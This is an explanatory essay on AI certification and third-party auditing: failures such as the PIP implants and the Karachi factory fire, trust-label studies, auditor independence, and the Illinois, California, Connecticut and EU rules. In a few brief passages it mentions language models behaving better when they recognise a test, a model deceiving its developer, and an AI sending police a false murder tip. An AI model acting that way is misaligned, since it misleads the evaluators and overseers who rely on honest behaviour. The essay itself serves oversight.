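European law required a notified body to assess breast implants before sale. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, appointed TÜV Rheinland, a German certification firm, which had to examine the design documents and audit PIP's quality system. In 2010, French authorities discovered that PIP had been using industrial silicone that didn't meet quality standards.

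TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008. According to the Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland announced every visit in advance and never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient who sued TÜV Rheinland in Germany, argued that delivery notes and invoices would have exposed the fraud.

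A French appeals court later made a similar point, saying that TÜV Rheinland should have noticed an "obvious discrepancy" between the amount of gel PIP bought from its only authorised supplier and the number of implants it made, according to DW's *PIP breast implants* (2021). The case involved more than 13,000 women, and the court ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay each plaintiff €3,000. Three months later, a Paris appeals court also found TÜV Rheinland negligent, Euronews' *PIP breast implant victims should receive compensation, rules Paris court* (2021) reports. About 2,700 women brought that case, according to Cyprus Mail (2021).

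The missing check needed no medical expertise. If a company buys enough approved gel for 1,000 implants and sells 5,000, the auditor should ask what is in the other 4,000. Brundage and colleagues recommend the same kind of accounting for AI companies at their third level of assurance, where an auditor compares a company's chips with its records of training runs. This kind of check works because, to fool the auditor, a company has to falsify several sets of records consistently, and its supplier holds one of them.

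The rules were part of the problem, though. Two German courts had rejected Schmitt's claim, and the appeal court considered regular announced visits sufficient when nothing seemed suspicious. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-219/15* (2017) confirms that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records. They had to act only when evidence suggested that a device might not comply. But an auditor who sees mainly what the manufacturer has prepared is unlikely to find such evidence.

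TÜV-Verband, the German certifiers' trade association, warns in *Medizinprodukte* that a planned reform of Europe's medical-device rules would largely abolish surprise visits. In a later statement, it objects to fewer independent checks and to exemptions from the AI Act. Its members earn money from such checks, but the warning is hard to dismiss after PIP.

The second disaster was a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, which killed more than 250 people in September 2012. Weeks earlier, the Italian certification firm RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes health and safety. RINA based its decision on inspections by a local partner.

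An SA8000 audit normally combines a site tour, a review of records and interviews with workers. This factory still got its certificate despite barred windows and too few usable exits, and many workers died in a fire because they couldn't get out. A Pakistani court found in 2020 that arsonists had started the fire, but that doesn't excuse the audit, since workers need a way out whatever the cause of a fire.

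Managers can unlock a door for an inspection and lock it again afterwards, so the auditors may not have seen everything that later killed people. Bars on windows are harder to hide. The audit therefore probably failed both because the inspectors saw the factory in better condition than usual and because they didn't act on the hazards they could see. A language model that behaves well when it recognises a test also gives inspectors a misleadingly good impression, without any manager having to arrange it.

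These cases show how certification fails but not how often. Nobody writes about the certified factories that didn't burn down.

### Where certification seems to have worked

SOC 2, the data-protection audit that AIUC is now combining with its own standard, is a commercial success. In its more demanding version, Type 2, the auditor tests whether a company's safeguards worked over a period of months. No general law requires the audit. It spread because large customers began asking for the report before signing a contract, so suppliers without one lost sales.

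SOC 2 produces a report, not a certificate. The customer can read what the auditor tested and which safeguards failed, usually after agreeing to keep it confidential, so a careful buyer learns much more than it could from a badge. But the company has a lot of say in what the audit covers. Security is always included, while privacy, for example, is optional. SOC 2's popularity shows that buyers want the report, not that companies with one suffer fewer breaches.

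Evidence on outcomes is better for ISO 9001, the quality management standard, which takes a similar approach to ISO/IEC 42001. In *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), David Levine and Michael Toffel studied a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Companies that adopted the standard were more likely to survive than similar ones that didn't, and their sales, employment and wages grew faster. Their injury rates fell slightly, but the total cost of injuries did not.

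Companies chose whether to adopt ISO 9001, so better-run companies may have been more likely to adopt it. Even so, the study is a reason not to dismiss management-system certificates as paperwork. But the gains were largest in business performance, which companies want anyway, and small for injuries, which aren't the standard's main focus. An AI company might likewise become better organised under ISO/IEC 42001 without its products becoming much fairer.

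For the most dangerous technologies, certification usually works alongside strict law. *Six lessons for an AI assurance profession to learn from other domains* (2023), from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, draws on interviews with experts from fields including aerospace, nuclear safety and medical devices. It reports that certification was consistently one of the last parts of the assurance system to mature, because it needs agreed standards and methods first. It also notes that accidents are extremely rare in aerospace and nuclear power, where governments impose safety rules. That record can't be credited to certification alone, since these industries also have licensing, accident investigators and regulators who can shut down operations.

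### Do people trust a labelled AI more?

People say they respond to AI labels. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023) surveyed 302 people in Switzerland for *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, choosing them to match the population by age and gender. Each person picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loans) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). Participants rated both from 0 to 100, learned about the Digital Trust Label, and then rated both again as if the AI had received it.

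| Average rating | Before | With the label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49 | 58 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 53 | 61 |
| Trust, low stakes | 67 | 73 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 72 | 76 |

The label made more difference when the stakes were higher, although people still trusted a labelled AI with an important decision less than an unlabelled AI with a trivial one. When asked directly, 81% preferred an AI with a label, but only 55% thought this label addressed their concerns.

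These figures probably overstate what a label would do in practice. The same people rated the same AI before and after reading a description of the label, so many could guess what the researchers were interested in. The study had no comparison group that rated the AI twice without a label. In ordinary life, people may not notice a small badge, and nobody in the study had to entrust a real job application to an AI. Far more people also use AI now than in 2023, and their own experience may matter more to them than a certificate.

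Scharowski and colleagues also interviewed 12 people, who were more critical. Some pointed out that the label didn't cover how often the AI was right, and worried that it could lead to "blind trust". Eleven of the 12 indicated that "security" covered what they had expected, but only two indicated this for "fair user interaction", the part of the label that would matter most to a rejected job applicant. People can therefore find a label reassuring while misunderstanding what it covers.

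The identity of the certifier matters too, though less than certifiers might hope. Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, a study published in 2024, asked 404 people in the UK about eight uses of AI, such as allocating social housing and reading medical scans. Each participant was told about only one kind of certifier, and rated their approval of it from 1 to 7:

| Certifier | Average approval |
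|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Nonprofit organisation | 4.47 |
| Commercial auditor | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

The government scored significantly higher than commercial auditors and companies, even though the researchers had chosen the UK partly because trust in government was low there. The preference was clear for health and public safety but not for finance or social services.

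People approved of a commercial auditor no more than of a company declaring its own compliance (bottom of the table), which is the most awkward result for the certification industry. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that participants may not have understood the difference. Another possibility is that they understood it and assumed that a paid auditor would say what the client wanted, as the auditors in Gujarat did. The study doesn't show which explanation is right. It also measured approval of certifiers, not trust in the AI they certify.

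### Warranted trust, or just more of it?

Neither study shows whether labels help people trust the right systems. Both used hypothetical AI, so participants had no good or bad products to tell apart. They would presumably have reacted the same way to a label that any company could buy.

Whether their extra trust is warranted depends on who gets the label. Suppose that half of all hiring tools treat women fairly, and compare three labels (the numbers are invented):

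| Label | Fair tools that get it | Unfair tools that get it | Labelled tools that are fair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 80% | 20% | 80% |
| Lax | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Attractive mainly to bad vendors | 40% | 80% | 33% |

An applicant who sees the strict label has good reason to trust the tool more. The lax label provides no information, and the third, which resembles TRUSTe's seal, is a reason for more caution. The applicant could see the same small badge in all three cases.

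Extra trust can do harm even when the label is accurate. Suppose a tool wrongly rejects 10% of suitable applicants, and a wary recruiter who checks its decisions reverses half of these errors. Then 5% of suitable applicants lose out. Now suppose certification makes the vendor reduce the error rate to 8%, but the recruiter sees the label, checks less carefully and reverses only a quarter of the errors. Then 6% lose out, although the tool has improved.

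A better experiment would give people real systems of different quality, with and without labels, and measure how often they followed good advice and caught bad advice. If a label made people rely more on every system equally, it would have increased their trust without helping them tell which systems deserved it.

### What would have to be true for AI?

The reform in Gujarat worked partly because somebody could repeat the auditor's measurement. This should be easier with AI in one respect, because a vendor can keep an exact copy of the certified version of a hiring tool and a second team can run the same applications through it, whereas the water leaving a factory changes every day. Scheme owners could re-check a random fifth of their auditors' results and base the auditors' pay on what they find. That would work for detection rates and other numbers, but much less well for matters of judgement,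 such as whether a notice to users is "reasonable".

Auditors in Gujarat also stopped depending on the factories they audited for their income. AI companies, by contrast, usually pick and pay their own assessors, though Transluce's unpaid work at OpenAI is an exception. Assigning auditors at random would require a pool of people qualified to examine any system, and that pool is still small for the most capable models.

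The PIP and Ali Enterprises cases suggest that auditors need evidence the company hasn't prepared for them. AI auditors can cheaply do the equivalent of a surprise visit by opening an ordinary customer account under another name and testing the product that customers get. This would help catch a vendor that submits one model for certification and sells another, and it gives a model fewer clues that it is being tested. It doesn't work for systems that only the company's staff can use, so those need evaluators inside the company.

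A bad result must also have consequences for the company. Large customers can impose them, as they did with SOC 2, and AI vendors that sell to banks or hospitals already face this pressure. Job applicants can't apply it, because the employer chooses the hiring tool. New York's bias audit doesn't oblige an employer with a bad result to do anything, so that employer is in roughly the position of a factory slightly over the pollution limit.

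Finally, the people who rely on a certificate must know what it covers. A company's purchasing department can read a long report and ask about the exceptions. An applicant sees a badge for a few seconds, if at all, and most of the people Scharowski and colleagues interviewed misunderstood its promise of fairness. Certification is therefore likely to work sooner for employers worried about leaked files than for applicants worried about unfair rankings.

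## Who decides whether an AI auditor is qualified and independent?

In most AI audits, the company being audited decides whether the auditor is qualified and independent. It chooses the auditor, pays the fee and agrees with the auditor on what to examine, usually without needing outside approval. Factories in Gujarat had much the same freedom before a reform that led their auditors to report more honestly. California has passed two laws that will regulate some AI auditors by 2029, but officials still have to write many of the rules.

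### How the client can bend a finding

Honest auditors can reach different results because they use different samples and make different judgements. Suppose the hiring tool's gap between men and women is slightly over the five-point limit, and each competent auditor has a 25% chance of measuring it as slightly under. If the vendor can hire four auditors in confidence and publish only the best result, its chance of getting a pass is:

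1 − 0.75⁴ = 68%

Companies can shop for favourable auditors even if no auditor lies. Brundage and colleagues want standard contract terms, partly to prevent this. They also suggest that auditors register their test plans in advance, as many scientists do. If the register were public, readers would notice when reports were missing.

The fee creates a different problem, because even if a contract forbids payment that depends on the result, the auditor may still want next year's work. Suppose a vendor's business brings an auditor $50,000 a year in profit, and the vendor will stay for five more years if it passes. A false pass is then worth $250,000 to the auditor. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, the penalty has to exceed $5 million for honesty to be more profitable. Many auditors would refuse to cheat anyway, but they might lose clients to those who would cheat.

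Auditors who take no fee can face similar pressure. Those who study the most capable models need the developer's permission to examine the next one, and Brundage and colleagues think this may lead auditors to avoid findings that could put future access at risk.

A company can also choose an audit scope that avoids its worst problems. The hiring tool's vendor might ask for an audit of warehouse jobs because it knows the tool does worse with nurses. Every figure in the report could be correct, but the report would omit the problem with nurses. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to widen the scope when they find something unexpected, and to list in the report what they left out and why.

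An auditor's reputation provides some protection. *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, by Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that testified for the California laws, gives the example of Arthur Andersen. The accounting firm collapsed because it had approved the books of the energy company Enron. But the risk of collapse didn't stop Andersen from approving them, and Enron's investors had already lost their money when Andersen collapsed.

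### How accreditation works for ISO/IEC 42001

A firm that certifies companies under ISO/IEC 42001 can ask a national accreditation body to check it against two other standards. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, a certifier can't sell its clients advice on building the systems it certifies. Anyone who has advised a client must stay off that client's audits for two years, and the people who audit a client can't also decide whether to certify it. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements specific to AI, such as what audit teams need to know about the technology. The accreditation body reviews the certifier's files and watches some of its auditors at work.

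The client still chooses and pays the certifier. ISO/IEC 17021-1 recognises this as a potential threat to impartiality but aims to manage it rather than end it.

This accreditation shows that a firm can assess how a company runs its processes, but not that the firm's staff could find out whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon, or work out from a company's chip use whether it had trained a secret model. Specialists such as METR and Apollo Research do that work.

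An accreditation body would have little to check these specialists against. Brundage and colleagues say that no generally accepted, sufficiently detailed criteria exist for auditing the most capable systems. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that designing tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know is still notoriously difficult, and that experts agree on little about the key risks.

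Evaluators have started to write their own rules. In December 2025, METR, Transluce, the research organisation RAND, AVERI (where Brundage works) and four other groups founded the AI Evaluator Forum. The forum's first standard, AEF-1, requires evaluators to disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company they are evaluating. This is useful, but most of the people who wrote the standard are themselves subject to it.

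The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in September 2026, calls for outside auditors or evaluators. Desai objects that it doesn't define who qualifies, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Her firm sells such audits and would probably gain from stricter rules, but her criticism is sound. Without those definitions, one company could hire a demanding outsider while another hired the firm that helped design its safeguards, and both could say they had kept the commitment.

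### An auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues want policymakers to create a body that oversees AI auditors. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a nonprofit that the US Congress set up after the scandals at Enron and elsewhere to oversee the auditors of listed companies. The AI version would set standards for auditors, inspect their work, fine them for serious violations and withdraw their accreditation. A government would have final approval over its standards. As a nonprofit, it could pay more than government salaries, which would help it compete with AI companies for staff.

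A second auditor can check an audit by repeating it with the same access. In the example above, if repeat audits raised the chance of discovering a false pass from 5% to 20%, the penalty needed to deter it would fall from $5 million to $1.25 million. A small audit firm might go bankrupt long before it paid $5 million, so raising the chance of discovery may deter cheating better than threatening a larger fine.

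Under the proposed tiered accreditation, auditors would first qualify in AI systems, audit methods and ethics, and could then earn endorsements in specialities such as cybersecurity or biosecurity. Organisations could gain accreditation based on their qualified staff and quality controls. People without accreditation could still do limited technical work on an audit, which would help train them.

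Brundage and colleagues also want cooling-off periods for people who move between audit firms and the companies they audit. An auditor who hopes to work for a client soon has a reason to be lenient. But long waits would exclude many of the people who understand these systems best, so a company's recent employees might be allowed to do narrow technical work under a lead auditor from outside the company. The lead auditor couldn't own shares in the company, and everyone else on the team would have to disclose any they own.

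Limits on how much of an auditor's income can come from one client are hard to apply in AI, because few companies build the most capable models. In other fields, a client that provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees may count as a threat to the firm's independence. An auditor with equal-sized clients would need at least seven to keep each below 15%. Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold, or that auditors could also serve other kinds of business.

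The PCAOB doesn't solve the payment problem, because listed companies still pay their own auditors. Brundage and colleagues discuss several other sources of money:

- *Insurers* lose money if an auditor misses a risk that leads to a claim, though unfair rejections rarely do.
- *A fund run by a regulator* would remove the direct link between auditor and client, but would depend on the regulator's competence and budget.
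- *Business customers* in high-stakes or regulated sectors want accurate findings, though each might prefer to let the others pay.
- *A levy on the industry* could be small. If the developers together earned $20 billion a year, a levy of 0.1% would raise $20 million, enough for up to 20 audits at their second level of assurance.

They don't recommend any of these yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work, but they want to see progress by the end of 2026. Changing who pays won't help much if the company can still choose the auditor, since a firm paid from a common fund would still need clients to pick it. The reform in Gujarat changed both who paid the auditors and who chose them.

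### What the states have passed

Several American states took up the question in 2026. Their laws call some of these auditors "independent verification organizations", or IVOs.

| Measure | Who approves auditors | What auditors must show or do | What remains to be written |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 813 | The Government Operations Agency designates IVOs | Show expertise and independence, and accept no fee that depends on the result | Criteria for designation and procedures for removal, due by January 1, 2028 |
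| California, AB 1405 | The same agency registers auditors | Describe their methods and follow rules on independence | The registry, its fees and a complaints system, due by January 1, 2029 |
| Connecticut, HB 5222 | The Department of Consumer Protection approves up to five IVOs | Propose acceptable levels of risk and ways to measure them | The application form, and each IVO's own standards |
| Virginia, HB 797 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet | The whole scheme, if legislators decide to create one |

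Both California laws took their final form on September 9, 2026. The reporter Richard Ramos writes that the governor's office described them as the nation's first standards for independent AI audits. But CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which reproduces the law, shows that the agency has until 2028 to develop criteria for judging auditors and only has to consider existing standards when it does so. An earlier version would have gone further. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a new state commission would have written minimum standards for AI systems and more advanced ones for systems that exceeded the legal requirements.

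SB 813 doesn't oblige any company to hire an IVO. AB 1405 is stricter in one respect, because from January 1, 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. Both laws define such an audit as an assessment of the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. An earlier draft of SB 813 instead covered assessments of whether the AI itself met minimum requirements for safety, efficacy, reliability or security. An auditor who tests a hiring tool for bias without examining the vendor's controls might therefore fall outside both laws.

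The registry will work more like a public list than a licence. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires auditors to list any accreditations they hold, but they don't need to have any. They must put together a competent team and follow widely recognised standards "to the extent appropriate standards are available". The agency may investigate complaints and can remove an auditor after giving it a chance to respond or fix the problem.

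It isn't clear who would complain about an auditor. A company that received a generous report has no reason to, and the law requires the auditor to give the report to the company, not to the public. Complaints are most likely to come from the auditor's own staff, whom AB 1405 protects from retaliation if they report misconduct.

The law's rules on independence are more specific than the Accord's. An auditor can't evaluate its own work or have interests that would reasonably be expected to impair its judgement, though a reasonable audit fee doesn't count as one by itself. A former employee of a company can't audit work they had a major part in there until 12 months after leaving. The final law bars auditors from seeking or accepting a job with the company only while they are working on the audit, so they can apply for one as soon as it ends. An earlier draft barred them from taking a job there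 for 12 months after the audit. The agency can still close this gap, because the law lets it adopt further professional standards.

Licensed accountants can satisfy the independence rules by following their own profession's rules, and the state accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This is reasonable for independence, because accountants already have enforceable rules on conflicts of interest. But an accountant may not know how to test a language model, and Desai warns that neither technical nor assurance experience automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

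The registry could be expensive. The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. If 100 registered auditors split the lower figure equally, each would pay $50,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily afford that, but a small specialist might not be able to.

Connecticut's pilot runs from October 1, 2027 to March 31, 2031. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026), each applicant names the harms it wants to prevent, defines an acceptable level of each risk, and proposes measurable targets. An IVO for hiring tools could define a five-point gap in detection rates as acceptable, and the state would decide whether to approve the IVO. This lets the state compare several approaches before it settles on one. But a private firm would first propose how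 much unfairness is acceptable, which is partly a political choice.

The state can also withdraw its approval of an IVO if a model the IVO verified causes the kind of harm the IVO was supposed to prevent, and the harm reflects a serious flaw in the IVO's methods. IVOs must have procedures for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, setting or intended use. The state must evaluate the pilot by December 31, 2028, only 15 months after the pilot begins, so there may be few cases to learn from.

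Virginia's bill also began as a licensing scheme, according to VPAP's *HB797* (2026). Legislators turned it into a study before the governor approved it. FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence; framework for person/entity acting as an independent verification org* (2026) dates the approval to April 8. The text in the Virginia General Assembly's *2026 Virginia Uncodified Acts* (2026) directs a legislative commission to study whether a framework for independent verification organizations is feasible and to report by November 1, 2026. The commission has to consider licensing only if it recommends a framework. The study has a budget of $25,000, according to the General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026).

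### Are there enough qualified people?

When Illinois passed a law requiring frontier developers to have yearly audits, a newspaper column republished as *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Bramwell, 2026) objected that the law "describes a profession that does not exist". This is only a slight exaggeration. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues estimated that organisations specialising in outside safety assessments of frontier AI had a few hundred full-time staff in total. METR had 21 to 50 and Apollo Research 15 to 20. The UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff, but it works for a government and can't simply take on clients.

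Whether that is enough depends on how many companies need audits and how deep the audits go. Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI uses six people for four months, or two person-years of work. Auditing ten developers twice a year at that depth would occupy 40 people full-time. A few hundred specialists could manage this, though many of them also do research and design tests. They couldn't stay inside every company for years, as the third level of assurance requires, or examine every hiring tool as well.

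Brundage and colleagues suggest training academic researchers, who already have many of the technical skills, and pairing specialist groups with large accounting firms. The expertise an auditor needs also depends on the system. A statistician who understands employment discrimination could test a hiring tool without expertise in biological weapons.

Fear of lawsuits could make the shortage worse. A small audit firm might earn $1 million from an AI company and be sued for many times that if the company's product caused a disaster. The firm may therefore refuse to audit the most dangerous systems, which need audits most. Brundage and colleagues propose legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow established practices. Without these conditions, the protection would also cover negligent certifiers, such as TÜV Rheinland in the breast implant case.

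### Could the industry control the overseers?

AI companies know the most about AI and have the most money to spend influencing rules about it. SB 813 requires the agency's working groups to include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The agency must also consult others, including consumer groups and unions, "as appropriate", but SB 813 doesn't guarantee them a seat in the working groups.

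Audit firms have interests too. California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification, as the source of the bill. Like many of those who wrote Brundage's paper, one of whom works at Fathom, the nonprofit may be too ready to believe that more auditing is the answer.

Excluding the industry would probably produce rules that don't fit the technology. Brundage and colleagues instead want an oversight body with varied funding and many board members from outside both the AI and auditing industries. Several governments could appoint and remove members, which would make it harder for any one government to take control. These safeguards seem sensible, but without their own technical staff, the outside members would have to rely on the industry's explanations.

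Competition between auditors is harder to deal with. If Connecticut approves five IVOs with different standards, a developer can apply to the most lenient one. The state can reduce this risk by rejecting weak proposals, but only if it has enough expertise to recognise them.

### Could a weak certificate protect a careless company?

A certificate could also make it harder for injured people to win in court. Suppose a certified medical chatbot gives a patient dangerous advice, and the patient sues its developer. The patient's position would have been very different under successive versions of SB 813:

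1. In an early draft, the certificate was a defence against liability for personal injury or property damage.
2. A later draft presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care. The patient could still win, but only by proving that it hadn't.
3. Under the final law, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The court can consider it along with everything else.

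A voluntary audit scheme may attract few companies unless certification gives them legal protection. But strong protection also gives them a reason to look for the most lenient auditor, since that auditor's certificate would protect them just as well in court.

As a compromise, Connecticut admits a certificate as evidence only in private lawsuits over personal injury or property damage, and only for the risks that the state approved the IVO to check. A company can't use it against the attorney general or a state agency. Under the act, this provision "shall not apply" to companies that acted recklessly, misled the IVO or ignored its required corrections. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) interprets this to mean that such companies can't use the certificate at all.

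California's final rule gives companies less incentive to seek an audit than the early drafts did, but it lets a court treat a thorough audit differently from a superficial one. AB 1405 should help courts tell the two apart, because it generally requires the auditor's report to describe any important gaps in the auditor's evidence or access. If the auditor never tested the chatbot's medical advice, the patient's lawyer could use the developer's audit report to show that.

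## Can certification be enforced?

A patient's lawyer can use an audit report in court only if the developer had an audit, and most AI developers aren't required to have one yet. Four sets of rules now call for some kind of assessment, but only the EU's AI Act will keep a product off the market for failing an outside assessment. The Act will require outside assessments for only some high-risk systems.

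| Rules | Who needs an assessment | Who carries it out | What the public sees | Who can punish a company | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | The six companies that signed | An external auditor or evaluator that each company hires | No findings, unless the company publishes them | Nobody | None |
| Illinois law | Developers of very large models with revenue above $500 million | An independent auditor that the developer hires | A summary and a redacted report | The state attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
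| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems on the Act's lists | Usually the provider, sometimes a notified body | For most listed uses, an entry in a public database | National authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the models | The developer, though the Commission can run its own evaluation | A summary of the training data | The Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
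| New York City's hiring law | Employers that use automated hiring tools | An independent auditor | A summary of the results | The city's consumer and worker protection department | $500, then $1,500 per violation |

### The White House Accord

President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. It is two pages long, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, and one of those pages holds the signatures. Each company promises four layers of control:

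1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry. The controls should also stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator also checks them.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

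As reported in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), the Accord does not require companies to publish the auditor's findings, though its signatories expect these measures to give the public confidence. A company could show a terrible report only to a few directors and still honour the Accord, as long as it fixed the problems. Reporting to a board committee is better than reporting only to management, but the committee may have less power at a company such as Meta, where the chief executive controls most of the votes that elect the directors.

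The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the six companies agreed on some with the administration's AI task force. According to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026), each company will form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by December 31, and will have minimum internal standards for those controls by January 31, 2027. The companies will also "aim to" have an independent board committee review their compliance by the January deadline, according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

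Oddly, the companies will hire their auditors a month before they are required to have minimum standards to audit against. An auditor could sensibly spend January planning, but it could also help write the standards, and would then be judging its own work.

It is unclear what would happen to a company that missed a deadline. Before the signing, House Speaker Mike Johnson referred to "consequences" for companies that fall short, according to *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026). But nobody announced a way to enforce the Accord, according to *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball), and Trump called it "morally binding". The task force has at least formally adopted a charter, so someone in government is responsible for asking the companies about their progress.

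That is more than the companies' 2023 promises to the White House had. If a signatory still has no auditor in January, journalists can ask why, and the company may find that embarrassing. But embarrassment has limits as a penalty, since Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause despite considerable embarrassment. Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese developers haven't signed the Accord, so nobody can hold them to it.

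### Illinois: compulsory audits, small fines

The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act in Illinois is the first American law that requires AI developers to undergo outside audits. The governor signed it on July 6, 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws of this kind. The state House had passed it 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The Daily Herald reports that OpenAI and Anthropic supported it.

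The audit rule covers developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, they must hire an independent auditor every year. According to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, the auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act, explains each deviation and recommends improvements. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls.

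Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes the auditor's formal right to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other apart from the fee, which can't depend on the result, but the developer chooses the auditor.

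Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It also sends a redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who alone can enforce the Act. So the attorney general starts with a copy the developer has redacted when deciding whether to sue. The developer must keep the full report for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterwards. The attorney general could presumably demand it during a lawsuit, but somebody would first have to suspect that the redacted passages mattered.

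A bad audit finding doesn't seem to be punishable in itself. Levi and colleagues give not publishing or sending a required document, not having the audit, and not reporting a critical safety incident as examples of failures that can lead to a fine. But from 2028, a large developer has to comply with its own published safety framework, so if an auditor discovers that it skipped a test the framework promised, the attorney general could probably sue over the skipped test. The audit would then be a source of leads for enforcement. Because the developer writes the framework itself, this gives it a reason to promise as little as possible.

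The fines are at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that just meets the revenue threshold, the maximum fines are 0.2% and 0.6% of annual revenue. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, $3 million is about 80 minutes of revenue.

Whether such fines deter a company depends on what it would save by breaking the law. An audit at Brundage and colleagues' third level of assurance would cost several million dollars a year, so a developer that refused the audit might save money even after paying the fine. The large developers probably won't refuse, because the attorney general would notice the missing report and the public would hear about it. They are more likely to buy a cheaper audit, since the Act requires competence and "generally accepted auditing standards" but the field has hardly any such standards.

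The fines look much less likely to deter a developer from releasing a model too early. If a month's delay would cost the developer $100 million in sales, a $3 million penalty gives it little reason to wait, even if it is certain to pay. The attorney general might count each breach separately, in which case twelve releases without the required safety report would cost up to $34 million, but we won't know whether a court would accept that count until the first lawsuit.

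The Act also focuses on catastrophic risk, which it defines as a risk that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, which generally requires an injury, a death, a catastrophe that has already begun, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police probably wouldn't qualify, and a hiring tool that unfairly rejected thousands of women certainly wouldn't. The tool's vendor is also unlikely to be large enough for the audit rule to apply.

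### The EU: large fines, mostly self-assessment

The AI Act requires a provider to complete a conformity assessment before it puts a high-risk system on the market, so a failure should stop the sale. However, the provider usually decides whether its own system has failed.

| Kind of system | Who assesses it | High-risk rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Most uses on the Act's list, including hiring, education, credit, policing and migration | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
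| Biometric systems, such as facial recognition | The provider, if it has fully applied standards that the EU recognises; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
| AI that forms part of a product with its own EU safety law, such as a lift | Whoever that law requires, which may be a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

The hiring tool's vendor checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documents with the Act's requirements, and confirms that it designed the tool as the documents describe. It then signs a declaration, adds the CE mark, which is also used on everyday products such as toasters and toys, and registers the tool in an EU database. If an outside assessor, called a notified body, took part, its identification number appears beside the mark, which otherwise looks the same. The Commission can extend the use of notified bodies to hiring and the other self-assessed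 uses without new legislation, but it hasn't done so.

A vendor that makes a false declaration in a self-assessment is breaking an enforceable rule, unlike a company that departs from its own published principles. National authorities can demand the vendor's documents, test the product and order it off the market. For most companies, the maximum fine for breaking the high-risk rules is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller firms face whichever is lower, so a vendor with a turnover of €10 million could pay at most €300,000. Misleading an authority or a notified body can cost up to €7.5 million or 1%. The Act also lets authorities fine a notified body that neglects its duties, whereas the women with faulty breast implants had to pursue the certifier through the courts for years.

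As a company grows, the two Illinois fines shrink as a percentage of its turnover, while the EU's stays at 3%. That is €15 million for a company with a turnover of €500 million and €600 million for one with €20 billion. The larger fine is big enough to weigh against the profits from an early release, if an authority is willing to impose it.

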